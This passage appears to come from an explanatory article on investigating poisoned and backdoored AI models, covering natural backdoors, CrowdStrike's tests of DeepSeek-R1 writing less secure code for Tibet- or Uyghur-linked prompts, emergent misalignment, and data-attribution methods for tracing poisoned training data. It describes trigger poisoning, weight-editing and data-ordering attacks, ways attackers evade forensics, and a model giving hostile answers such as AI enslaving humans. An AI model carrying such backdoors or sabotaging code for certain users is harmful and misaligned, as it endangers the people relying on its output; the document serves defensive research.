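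The method works well as a defence. In a test with 1.5% of the images poisoned, the backdoored network classified only 19.9% of triggered images correctly. Khaddaj and colleagues removed the 10% of training images that their method ranked highest and trained again, which raised accuracy on triggered images to 85.1% and lowered accuracy on ordinary ones by 1.6 points. At least 85% of the images they removed were clean. This matters little for defence, but it means that an image's removal is weak evidence that its supplier poisoned it.

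The assumption also doesn't help show whether a trigger was planted. Every dataset has a strongest feature, even if nobody has tampered with it. If a natural feature is stronger than the planted one, the method will identify the natural one. That is reasonable for a defender, because an attacker could exploit either one, but an investigator would be wrong to take the natural feature for the attacker's work.

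### Backdoors that nobody planted

Natural backdoors are common. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched for them in 56 models downloaded from the internet, including 20 ImageNet classifiers from the official website of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. They looked for natural triggers of the same form as those used in 20 published kinds of planted backdoor. A trigger had to be a fixed way of changing inputs that switched the model's answer on most of them without changing what a person would see.

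They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, found at most 65. The table gives three of their examples.

| Model | Natural trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, an image classifier | A patch covering 0.9% of the picture | Gave the target label to 93.8% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images |
| DenseNet-161, an image classifier | A pattern whose place and pixels depend on the picture | Turned every cat tested into a bird |
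| A model that judges whether reviews are favourable | The word "tomatoes" | Reversed the verdict on 90% of test reviews |

The size of a trigger doesn't show whether somebody planted it. The natural patch for VGG16 was about 22 × 22 pixels, while a planted patch that Tao and colleagues used for comparison was about 48 × 48. Removing a backdoor by retraining doesn't show that it was planted either, since retraining removed the natural backdoors they studied while reducing accuracy by less than 2%.

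Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the dataset's composition, and also to the model's architecture and how it learns. They assumed the 56 models were clean, and a few might not have been, but widespread natural weaknesses are much more plausible than 56 secret attacks.

If nearly every clean classifier has a working trigger somewhere, the likelihood ratio for finding one is close to 1. An investigator needs more specific evidence, such as how the trigger was found. A search with access to the weights can try a vast number of patches and keep the best, so it is likely to succeed even on a clean model. A clean model would be much less likely to respond to the exact string that investigators had found in a suspect's messages.

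The model's response can also help distinguish a planted backdoor from an accident. A classifier has a limited number of labels, so a natural trigger can easily produce the one an attacker would want. A command that downloads a script from a particular address is less likely to be an accident, because the address has to come from somewhere. In the pretraining experiments on coding agents, the clean models never produced the attacker's command. A response that clean models often produce, such as insecure code, is much weaker evidence of a planted backdoor.

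### DeepSeek-R1 and the prompts about Tibet

The suspicious behaviour in CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is writing insecure code. CrowdStrike, a US security company, tested R1, a 671-billion-parameter language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Anyone can download R1's weights, and CrowdStrike ran the model directly to keep filters in DeepSeek's app from affecting the results.

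The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. Each task came with a short instruction that began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", with varied endings. Some endings named a kind of customer, such as a financial institution, and some added a place or group, such as "based in Tibet" or "run by Uyghurs". There were 121 variants, including the one with nothing added. The researchers ran each task five times with each variant, giving 30,250 answers per model. Another language model scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

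R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with nothing added to the prompt, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for "an industrial control system based in Tibet". The rate rose by 8.2 percentage points, a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

CrowdStrike also asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community, using several of the suspect terms at once. R1 built a working site, but anyone could open its administrator's page without logging in. When CrowdStrike repeated the request, every site had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. Sites for a football fan club had far less severe flaws. CrowdStrike doesn't say how many sites it requested.

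Mentions of Tibet and the Uyghurs look like triggers, although their effect on R1 is much weaker than the effects of the planted backdoors described earlier. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to assess why R1 responds this way. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an AI-summarised entry in a public database of AI incidents, is less careful and calls the flawed code a direct consequence of the system's use and training.

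### How strong is the statistical evidence?

Each variant had 50 × 5 = 250 runs. If the runs were independent, the standard error, which is the typical size of a difference produced by chance alone, would be

√(0.19 × 0.81/250 + 0.272 × 0.728/250) ≈ 0.0375,

or about 3.75 points. The rise of 8.2 points is therefore about 2.2 standard errors. Chance would produce a difference at least that large, in one direction or the other, about 3% of the time.

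That would be reasonable evidence from a single comparison, but CrowdStrike compared 120 variants with the plain instruction. Even if none of the additions had any effect, we would expect three or four variants to differ from it by that much. A standard correction for 120 comparisons would require a difference of about 3.5 standard errors, or a vulnerability rate of around 33% rather than the 27.2% CrowdStrike found.

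This calculation could understate the strength of the evidence, because CrowdStrike gave R1 the same 50 tasks under every variant. Some tasks probably produce vulnerable code nearly every time and others almost never. Comparing each task with itself removes that variation. If differences between tasks accounted for half of the total variation, the same rise would be about 3.1 standard errors. But the five runs of a task count as only one test of whether the effect extends to other tasks. If the word "Tibet" affected only a few of the 50, the result would be weak evidence about programming in general.

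The comparison also has a problem, because the prompt mentions an industrial control system as well as Tibet. CrowdStrike had given some of its results to the Washington Post two months earlier. According to the newspaper's report, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, 22.8% of answers for industrial control systems contained flaws when no place or group was mentioned. If the September and November figures come from the same data, nearly half of the rise from 19% to 27.2% has nothing to do with Tibet.

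Both figures correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 250: 57 without Tibet and 68 with it. The difference of 11 vulnerable answers is about 1.1 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time.

R1's answers were unsafe much more often, 42.1% of the time, when the request said that the Islamic State would run the industrial control system. R1 also refused 61% of requests for the Islamic State, and CrowdStrike probably excluded these refusals, since no whole number out of 250 gives 42.1%. That would leave about 100 answers, which makes the rise from 22.8% about 3.4 standard errors. This is the best evidence in the published figures that the customer's identity affects R1's code. It is only weak evidence about Chinese politics, however, since Western models won't help the Islamic State either.

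CrowdStrike reports that mentioning Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China), Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code. That could well be true. If ten variants mentioned Tibet, combining them would give 2,500 runs, and even a five-point rise over an equally large comparison group would exceed four standard errors. But CrowdStrike doesn't publish combined figures, and it doesn't say which statistical test it used or whether it corrected for the number of comparisons.

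### Could the scoring be wrong?

To check the language model that acted as judge, a person at CrowdStrike scored 85 randomly chosen answers and found that the model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. At that rate, it would misjudge about 22 of 250 answers, while the whole rise from 19% to 27.2% amounts to about 20 answers.

Scoring errors that had nothing to do with the customer would tend to hide a real difference instead of creating one. A false difference could arise if the judge scored code more harshly when it contained the word "Tibet", which could easily appear in a page title, for example. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it removed such clues, and 85 answers spread over 121 variants are too few to reveal a bias against one of them. CrowdStrike could rule this out by replacing the names in the code and scoring it again.

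A programmer who posts as gersonkroiz tried to repeat CrowdStrike's result with a collaborator. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* reports that two of CrowdStrike's triggers made no noticeable difference, compared with a control, on 20 tasks run five times each. The triggers also made no noticeable difference when the judge had to answer only yes or no about a particular flaw. R1 also solved ordinary programming problems normally, even when the prompt was strongly hostile to the Chinese Communist Party.

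These tests were small. With 100 runs per variant and the rates CrowdStrike reported, a real rise of 8.2 points would be only 1.4 standard errors, so the test would miss it more often than not. The judge also classed 85% of the control answers as vulnerable, compared with CrowdStrike's 19%, which left little room for a rise. One commenter read the answers and agreed that the code was insecure. gersonkroiz notes that the pair had no background in security and that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its method.

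Another of their tests used 282 tasks from CyberSecEval 4, a public set of tests created by Meta and CrowdStrike, and checked the code for known kinds of flaw with a program instead of an AI judge. Again, they saw no noticeable difference. If the flaw rates had been like CrowdStrike's, this test would have had about a two-in-three chance of detecting the rise. The failed replication therefore makes a large, general effect less likely but doesn't rule out a small one.

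Anyone who tries again should also check which copy of R1 they are using. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. R1's answers differed significantly from those of a group of mostly Western models, but the answers from a copy hosted by Amazon did not. Nobody has shown that the two copies also write different code.

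### Other models and other customers

In *What's in America's Code?* (2026), the US defence contractor Booz Allen reports tests of four Chinese models and one American one, using instructions modelled on CrowdStrike's. When the customer was a US federal agency, the vulnerability score rose by 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and by 20% or less for MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It didn't change for Kimi K2.5 and fell by 18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026), these figures come from a single task, building an administrator's console.

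Booz Allen included Tibet, Falun Gong and the Uyghurs among its 27 variants, but its main finding concerns American customers, so it does not replicate the Tibet result. The two studies also differ on American customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, CrowdStrike got the most secure code from R1 when the projects were for American clients. Both results may be right, since the studies tested different models. But if a theory of political sabotage fits either result equally well, the two results give it little support.

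Booz Allen also scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs, which it attributes to refusals. This can bias the comparison. If a model refuses the simpler requests from one customer but not from another, the remaining answers will differ in quality even if the model treats both customers alike when it writes code. The report is also inconsistent about refusals. It says that every Chinese model always refused the China-related version of each request, but its chart shows an average refusal rate of 8% for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

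A separate test gives some support to the Qwen3-Coder result. The Russian news report *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026) describes work by Hirundo, an AI security company. Hirundo found vulnerabilities in 70% of the applications that Qwen3-Coder wrote for a US defence contractor and 59% of those it wrote for a Chinese one. The report doesn't give the number of applications tested. The gap would equal two standard errors with about 150 applications for each customer. It disappeared after Hirundo modified the model, but that could happen whether the gap was planted or accidental.

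A study of American models shows how easily a gap like this can appear. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B descriptions of different users and checked 16,117 pieces of code for security problems. The number of problems ranged from 34 to 71 depending on the user, with 48 for the neutral description. The researchers found no systematic pattern. If each user received about the same amount of code, someone who reported only the worst case could claim a 48% rise over the neutral description, slightly more than CrowdStrike's figure for Tibet.

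Booz Allen says that the models did not generate backdoors, and Help Net Security adds that the evidence stops short of showing deliberate insertion.

### What could have caused it?

Even if a careful replication found that R1 writes worse code for Tibetans, the result would have at least four possible explanations, and more than one could be true.

R1 may have learned an ordinary association from text in which certain places and groups appear beside poor code, or beside words about crime and danger. One suggestion in the Washington Post's report was that programming projects from Tibet might be of lower quality or come from less experienced developers. An irrelevant detail might also distract the model. A learned association would require nothing unusual in DeepSeek's training, and it would explain the results for the Islamic State as well as Tibet. If this explanation is right, other models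 trained on similar text should show the same pattern. CrowdStrike tested several Western models but doesn't publish their results for each variant, so readers can't check this.

The behaviour could be a side effect of censorship training. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and a US government evaluation by NIST (2025) found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. In CrowdStrike's tests, R1 also refused 45% of requests for code for Falun Gong. In some of those cases, its written reasoning described the group as sensitive and then laid out a detailed plan for the program, but the answer was only an apology and a refusal. CrowdStrike ran the model without outside filters, so the refusals must come from the weights.

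Training a model to refuse some requests could plausibly make its answers to similar requests shorter or less complete. The Islamic State results fit this explanation, since R1 often refused those requests and often wrote flawed code when it answered. The Tibet results fit less well, because R1 did not refuse those requests outright. Comparing many groups would help test the explanation by showing whether those R1 refuses more often also get worse code when it does answer.

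**Emergent misalignment** occurs when training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and gave no warning. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

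In a control experiment, the requests in the training examples said that the insecure code was for a security class, and the hostile answers did not appear. The code was the same, so the model seems to have learned something from the apparent deception of the user in the original examples. In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when a trigger was present, and the hostile answers then appeared mainly with the trigger. A backdoor can therefore switch on a much wider range of behaviour than the training examples contain.

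In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues also produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about sport. The same year, researchers at OpenAI found an internal feature, associated with villainous characters, that became more active in misaligned models. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it in the misaligned models reduced their misbehaviour.

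CrowdStrike suggests that political training may have taught R1 to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with negative characteristics, so that the model behaves negatively when they appear in a prompt. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, calls the concern about Chinese models and emergent misalignment justified. But Betley and colleagues trained a model on insecure code and got hostile answers, while CrowdStrike's theory requires the reverse effect, in which political training leads to insecure code. Experiments with medical and other advice show that the training data doesn't have to be code. None of these experiments trained a model to follow a party line and then tested the code it wrote.

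Anyone with R1 could test this theory. If the word "Uyghurs" makes R1 hostile in general, the model should also give Uyghurs worse medical or financial advice. If censorship training only makes its answers less complete, the advice should be incomplete but not hostile. Because R1's weights are public, an investigator could also check whether the word activates a feature like the one OpenAI found.

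DeepSeek could have deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code for certain groups, with or without government instructions. CrowdStrike considers this unlikely. R1 writes vulnerable code for 19% of requests that mention no group, so raising that rate by a few percentage points would have gained a saboteur very little. The trigger is also impractical, because few Tibetan engineers would tell a coding assistant where they are based. DeepSeek published the weights too, so anyone could look for the effect.

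On the other hand, a small effect would be easy to deny, and a saboteur might accept a low success rate across millions of requests. The written reasoning that CrowdStrike quotes contains no plan to weaken code, but a trained behaviour doesn't have to appear in the reasoning. The evidence doesn't rule out sabotage, but it isn't clearly more probable under sabotage than under the other explanations, so it shouldn't make anyone much more confident that sabotage occurred.

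DeepSeek might be able to rule out some of these explanations. It had not replied to the Washington Post's request for comment when the findings first appeared, according to Tom's Hardware.

### Which comparison models would help?

Some useful comparison models already exist. DeepSeek made smaller relatives of R1 by training existing models on R1's answers. CrowdStrike tested one of them, R1-distill-llama-70B, and found that it was often even more biased than R1. It began as a Llama model from Meta, whose weights are also public, so a university with enough processors could give both models the same tasks. If only the distilled model wrote worse code for Tibetans, the cause would have to lie in the training DeepSeek added, and ordinary associations in Llama's original training data could not explain it alone. The test would not show why R1's answers had that effect.

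| Comparison | What it could help to show | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| R1-distill-llama-70B and the Llama model it began as | Whether training on R1's answers introduced the effect | Anyone with enough processors |
| R1 and R1-Zero, a sibling that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone | Whether the effect came from R1's other post-training | Anyone with more processors |
| R1 and R1 1776, a version that the company Perplexity fine-tuned to answer censored questions | Whether reducing censorship also reduces the effect | Anyone with more processors |
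| New models with and without censorship training on an invented group | Whether such training can make code less secure | A university or company |
| R1 trained again without the political examples | Whether those examples did so in R1 | DeepSeek |

R1-Zero and R1 1776 are less exact comparisons. R1-Zero had none of R1's supervised fine-tuning, so it can't isolate the effect of any political training within it. The additional training Perplexity used to make R1 1776 might have weakened either a planted backdoor or a side effect of censorship, so a drop in vulnerable code would fit both explanations.

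The experiment with an invented group would separate the explanations more clearly, because a model has no earlier associations with the group. Researchers could fine-tune one set of models to refuse questions about the group, a second set on hostile descriptions of it, and a third on poor code written for it. A fourth set would receive the same amount of training about an unrelated subject. All of the models would then write code for the group, and a judge that couldn't see the group's name would score it. Each set might produce different kinds of flaws, which would give investigators a pattern to look for in R1. But the experiment could show only what each kind of training can do, not which kind DeepSeek used.

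Only the last comparison in the table removes the suspected cause from R1 itself, and it requires training data and settings that DeepSeek has not published. DeepSeek would have to repeat the training several times and separate the political examples from any examples of deliberately insecure code, because removing both at once would not show whether the behaviour came from sabotage or a side effect. CrowdStrike notes that Chinese law requires AI providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities, so a Chinese regulator could ask DeepSeek for those examples, but a foreign customer would need the company's cooperation.

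## Can the behaviour be traced to particular training data?

Suppose an investigator, unlike the outsiders studying R1, has all the training data, the finished model and the training settings. The investigator also has one recorded failure, a photograph of a stop sign that the model classified as a speed limit, and wants to know which training examples produced that answer. Researchers call estimating how much particular training examples contributed to a model's behaviour data attribution. This section assumes that the list of training data is accurate, and the next section covers how anyone could check it.

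### Training again without the suspects

If other evidence already points to a batch of 100 pictures, the investigator can train several models with the batch and several without it, then test them all on the photograph. Without such evidence, the investigator has to search the whole training set, which in CIFAR-10 is 50,000 pictures. If one training run took ten minutes, leaving out each picture in turn would take 347 days, and doing each run five times to average out random differences would take almost five years.

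Retraining a model with one picture removed at a time would test only the effect of single pictures, but poisoned examples usually work as a group. A training set of 50,000 pictures has 2^50,000 possible groups, which is too many to test. For a language model, even one retraining run is expensive.

### Estimating the effect of one example

Influence functions estimate what would have happened if training had left out one example, without training again. The formula is

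I(z, f) ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(f)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here z is a training example, n is the number of training examples, and f is the failure, meaning the photograph together with the wrong label. The result is the estimated rise in the model's loss on the failure when z is left out. A large positive number means that the model would have been less confident in its wrong answer without z. The terms are easiest to read from right to left:

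- **∇L(z)** is the gradient of the loss on z. For each weight, it gives the rate at which that loss changes as the weight increases, so it measures how hard z pulls on the weight.
- **H⁻¹** converts that pull into movement. H, the Hessian, describes how steeply the average training loss curves in each direction. If the other examples hold a weight firmly in place, removing z barely moves it.
- **∇L(f)** is the gradient of the loss on the failure. Multiplying by it converts the movement of the weights into a change in the wrong answer.
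- **1/n** appears because z is only one of n examples in the average.

Suppose a model has a single weight and 1,000 training examples, the gradients are 3 for z and 2 for the failure, and H is 0.5. The influence is (1/1,000) × 2 × (1/0.5) × 3 = 0.012, so leaving out z would raise the loss on the wrong answer by 0.012. Because the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability, this would multiply the probability of the wrong answer by about 0.988.

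The formula assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped and that training has reached the bottom. But a deep network's loss has many valleys, and engineers often stop training before reaching the bottom of one. H is also enormous, with a trillion entries for a network of a million weights, so programs have to approximate it.

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) ran into these problems in *Poison Forensics* when they tried influence functions on a BadNets attack against CIFAR-10. Precision (the share of flagged examples that were poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples that the method flagged) were both below 69%. On ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

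### When no single document matters

A more accurate estimate of the effect of leaving out one example would still miss some causes. Suppose an attacker put 250 poisoned documents into a training set when 100 would have been enough. If the investigator removes any one document, 249 remain and the behaviour doesn't change, so every document scores zero. If the investigator removes all 250, the behaviour stops. Adding up the individual scores gives 250 × 0 = 0 for a group that was entirely responsible. (In a real model, each removal might weaken the behaviour very slightly, but by less than the random variation between training runs.)

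Testing suppliers can also fail to identify the cause. If five suppliers each provided 50 of the documents, and 100 documents are enough to cause the behaviour, it will persist after any three suppliers' documents are removed. An investigator who tests the suppliers one, two or three at a time will clear all five.

Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) prove an extreme version of this in *UTrace*. They consider ideal training, which always finds the model with the lowest possible loss, and a kind of model flexible enough to fit the clean and poisoned data equally well. The lowest-loss models are the same for any nonzero proportion of poison, so a single poisoned contribution is enough to produce them. Real training needs a minimum amount of poison, but an attacker can supply more than that.

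The Shapley value, from game theory, is one way to divide the responsibility. Each document's share is the probability that it switches the behaviour on when the 250 documents are added in a random order. The hundredth document always does this, and every document is equally likely to be hundredth, so each gets 1/250 of the responsibility and each supplier gets a fifth. Calculating the Shapley value for a real model would require training on a huge number of different subsets.

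Training models on random parts of the data, as Khaddaj and colleagues did, can also reveal a document's effect, but only if the parts are the right size. A random half of the data would contain about 125 of the 250 documents, so nearly every model would still misbehave. A random 40% would contain about 100, so roughly half the models would misbehave. Including a particular document would then raise the chance of misbehaviour by about five percentage points, and the investigator would need about 1,600 models for this difference to reach two standard errors.

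### Testing groups

Shan and colleagues avoid scoring single examples. Their method, also called Poison Forensics, repeatedly divides the data into two groups and discards a group that did not contribute to the failure:

1. For each training example, it calculates how the weights in the last layer would start to move if training taught the model to give every label the same probability on that example. Examples that produce similar movements have had similar effects on the model.
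2. It uses these movements to sort the examples into two clusters.
3. It makes the model "unlearn" a cluster. Instead of retraining from scratch, it fine-tunes the model to give equal probabilities on the examples in that cluster and the usual labels on all the others.
4. It shows the model the recorded failure again. If the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the cluster is innocent and the method discards it.
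5. It divides the remaining examples and repeats the test until it can't discard any more.

In the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, the average loss on the recorded failures was 0.09, which corresponds to about 91% confidence in the attacker's label. Unlearning an innocent cluster reduced the loss to 0.02, or about 98% confidence, while unlearning a poisoned cluster raised it to 6.91, or about 0.1% confidence.

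Shan and colleagues tested six attacks. Two of them, Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew, use no trigger. The poisoned pictures in these attacks keep their correct labels, but they make the model misclassify one particular picture that the attacker leaves unaltered. Each row of the table gives the average for 1,000 failures, and two further tests on ImageNet gave similar results.

| Attack and data | Precision | Recall |
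|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| BadNets, ImageNet | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Optimised trigger, faces | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Eyeglasses as the trigger, faces | 99.5% | 97.1% |
| Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| Clean-label backdoor, malware | 99.2% | 98.2% |

In the first row, 5,000 of the 50,000 pictures were poisoned. The method found about 4,945 of them and wrongly flagged about 25 clean ones. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a backdoor's trigger, and here it was adapted to search the training data for that trigger. It did almost as well on the same attack but found nothing when the trigger was a pair of eyeglasses.

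In the eyeglasses attack, the poisoned pictures that the method missed had hardly contributed to the attack's success. When Shan and colleagues removed those pictures and trained again, the attack success rate fell by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they removed the same number of poisoned pictures at random. The method therefore finds pictures that contributed to the failure, which are not always the same as the pictures somebody tampered with.

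That difference could also harm an innocent supplier. If a classifier learned to misread yellow squares from ordinary photographs of signs beside yellow posts, those photographs would probably form a cluster too, and unlearning them would remove the failure. Shan and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 images altered to fool an unpoisoned model and on 500 ordinary mistakes. It never wrongly attributed a failure to poisoning, but they didn't test natural backdoors like the one in this example.

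Shan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the method worked. In these tests, attackers could hide their data only by weakening the attack. One attacker added harmless "helper" pictures to fill the gap between the poisoned and clean clusters. The researchers summarise the worst loss from any of these tactics as less than 4%, but their table for the face-recognition attack shows precision falling from 99.8% to 94.1% with 10,000 helpers. With that many helpers, the attack worked only 21% of the time, and with 15,000 it stopped working altogether.

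### Comparing directions

Other methods measure the direction in which each example pushes the model, rather than calculating what would happen without it. In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) explain why influence functions so often miss poisoned data. By the end of training, the model may have learned the poisoned examples so well that its loss on them is close to zero, which makes their gradients, and therefore their influence scores, close to zero too.

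One experiment added 150 handwritten zeros, labelled as aeroplanes, to 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of frogs and aeroplanes. Networks trained with the zeros always classified new zeros as aeroplanes, while networks trained without them classified new zeros almost at random, so the 150 pictures had clearly caused the behaviour. Yet none of the existing influence estimators consistently ranked the zeros among the five most influential pictures, and influence functions ranked pictures of frogs highest.

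To correct this, Hammoudeh and Lowd divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. Their best method, GAS, uses checkpoints saved during training. At each one, it measures the cosine similarity between an example's gradient and the failure's gradient, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It adds up these similarities, giving more weight to checkpoints where training took larger steps. With the corrected gradients, the estimators scored up to 25 times higher at ranking the zeros.

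GAS also works better when many documents cause a behaviour together. At a given checkpoint, an example's score doesn't depend on how many copies of it are in the training set, so all 250 poisoned documents can score highly. But a high score means only that learning from a document pushes the model toward the failure. It doesn't show that the failure would stop without that document, or even without all the high-scoring documents. The investigator still has to remove them and retrain the model to show that, although the scores narrow down which documents to remove.

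### Tracing a contributor

UTrace is designed for systems that use cryptography to let groups such as hospitals or banks train a model together without showing one another their data. It uses GAS to score every example, then gives each contributor the average of their highest scores. Averaging the top 32 worked well in experiments by Rose and colleagues. Averaging all of a contributor's scores would let them hide a few poisoned pictures among thousands of harmless ones.

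Rose and colleagues compared UTrace with a method that unlearns each contributor's data in turn. Ten contributors, one to four of them malicious, supplied pictures from CIFAR-10. Both methods flagged a contributor whose score passed a threshold, which they set so that ordinary mistakes by clean models would rarely lead to a contributor being flagged. The table shows the share of malicious contributors that each method identified.

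| Attack | UTrace, one malicious | UTrace, four malicious | Unlearning, one malicious | Unlearning, four malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Mislabelled subgroup | 72.2% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 1.6% |
| Witches' Brew | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent (an image attack) | 35.3% | 0.2% | 79.4% | 9.4% |
| BadNets designed to defeat unlearning | 99.8% | 90.0% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

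Spreading the poisoned data among more people usually makes the culprits harder to identify. In the last row, the attackers gave many of the poisoned pictures random labels, and the backdoor made the model give each kind of picture a different wrong label. With one malicious contributor, the unlearning method was barely better than guessing in this case. The average of 1 divided by the culprit's rank was 0.32, compared with 0.29 for a random ranking of ten people.

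In every Witches' Brew test, UTrace ranked a malicious contributor first, but when there were four malicious contributors, it never produced enough evidence to accuse any of them. An investigator could still reasonably use the ranking to decide whose records to examine first.

In federated learning, another way to train a model jointly, each participant trains a copy on their own data and sends the changes in its weights to a server, which combines them. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced FLForensics to find malicious participants by measuring how much each participant's changes reduced the loss on the failure.

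This score alone could make an honest participant look like the attacker. A motorway authority might contribute thousands of genuine speed-limit signs, making the model more likely to answer "speed limit" for any input, including the stop sign with the yellow square. FLForensics therefore calculates a second score using a random input labelled "speed limit". The motorway authority would score high on both inputs, while the attacker would score high mainly on the stop sign. The random input is a control, like the fake triggers in the Gaperon experiments.

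Jia and colleagues also found that Poison Forensics and GAS become less accurate on unbalanced data, where some labels have many more examples than others, even when one organisation holds all the data. Real collections are often unbalanced, so the high scores in earlier tests may not carry over to an actual investigation. Several of those tests used CIFAR-10, whose categories are all the same size.

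An attacker's success may also depend on someone else's data. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) put several attacks into the same collection of road-sign pictures. The model learned all the backdoors, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. One attack, which used a single pixel as the trigger, failed completely on its own but succeeded more than 90% of the time alongside the others. This backdoor therefore depended on both the pictures with the pixel and at least some of the other attackers' pictures, although none of the latter contained its trigger.

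### Searching a language model's training data

A language model may train on billions of documents, and calculating a gradient for each one takes a lot of computation. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used an approximation of H that worked with models of up to 52 billion parameters. They saved time by first selecting passages that shared words with the prompt. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched more than 160 billion tokens without this kind of filter to find passages that influenced a model with 8 billion parameters.

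"Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining" reports that the passages that state a fact are often not the ones that most influence a model's answer about it. An ordinary word search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, while the paper's tracing method was better at finding passages that affected the answer. A training document that describes a model's failure may therefore be on the same subject without having caused the failure.

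A word search is still a sensible first step if the output is distinctive. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes seconds to find exact matches between a model's answer and trillions of tokens of its training data. Its developers warn users not to treat a match as a cause. For the poisoned coding agents, a search for the attacker's web address would probably have found the poisoned documents immediately. A word search wouldn't help with a model that writes insecure code, because insecure code is also common in unpoisoned documents.

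Researchers disagree about how far to trust influence scores at this scale. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that the scores performed poorly in most of its tests. One reason it gives is that a change in a model's weights does not reliably correspond to a change in its behaviour.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gets much closer to the results of actual retraining. It works backward through the training run to calculate how slightly changing each example's weight would have changed the final output. This requires repeating the run exactly, so the investigator needs the order of the data and the random numbers. MAGIC estimates the effect of removing a group by adding up the effects of its members, so its estimate for the 250 documents would be about zero.

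Any of these methods can give misleading results when a model is trained in stages. The backdoor in the poisoned coding agents grew stronger during clean fine-tuning, so a search of the fine-tuning data alone could rank harmless examples of commands as the main cause and miss the poisoned web pages.

### Causes that the data does not show

A method that ranks training examples by their influence on a behaviour will always put some example first, even when the attacker edited the weights, as in Lazarus, and the cause isn't in the data. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) describes attacks that edit the weights of image classifiers. The attacker makes neurons that matter little for ordinary images respond to the trigger, and strengthens their connections to the chosen label. The attacks succeeded more than 96% of the time on four datasets and four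 kinds of network. Shan and colleagues exclude this kind of attack from what their method can trace.

Retraining can lead an investigator to blame a data supplier for a backdoor that someone added by editing the model's weights. Suppose the investigator trains a new model without the suspected supplier's pictures and finds that the trigger no longer works. The trigger would have stopped working whichever pictures were left out, because nobody edited the new model's weights. To avoid this mistake, the investigator must also train a model on all the data. If the trigger doesn't work in that model either, the pictures alone don't explain the backdoor.

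The same test would raise suspicion about an attack that changes only the order of the training data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues showed in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) that an attacker can plant a backdoor by choosing which ordinary examples go in each batch. A search for poisoned examples would find nothing, because all of them are genuine. Retraining in the original order would bring the backdoor back, but shuffling the data first would remove it.

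Sometimes training data causes a behaviour, but nobody can tell by reading the data. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano. The researchers instructed one copy, the "teacher", to love owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They kept only answers that consisted of numbers in the right format, and fine-tuned another copy, the "student", on 10,000 of them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student answered "owl" about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

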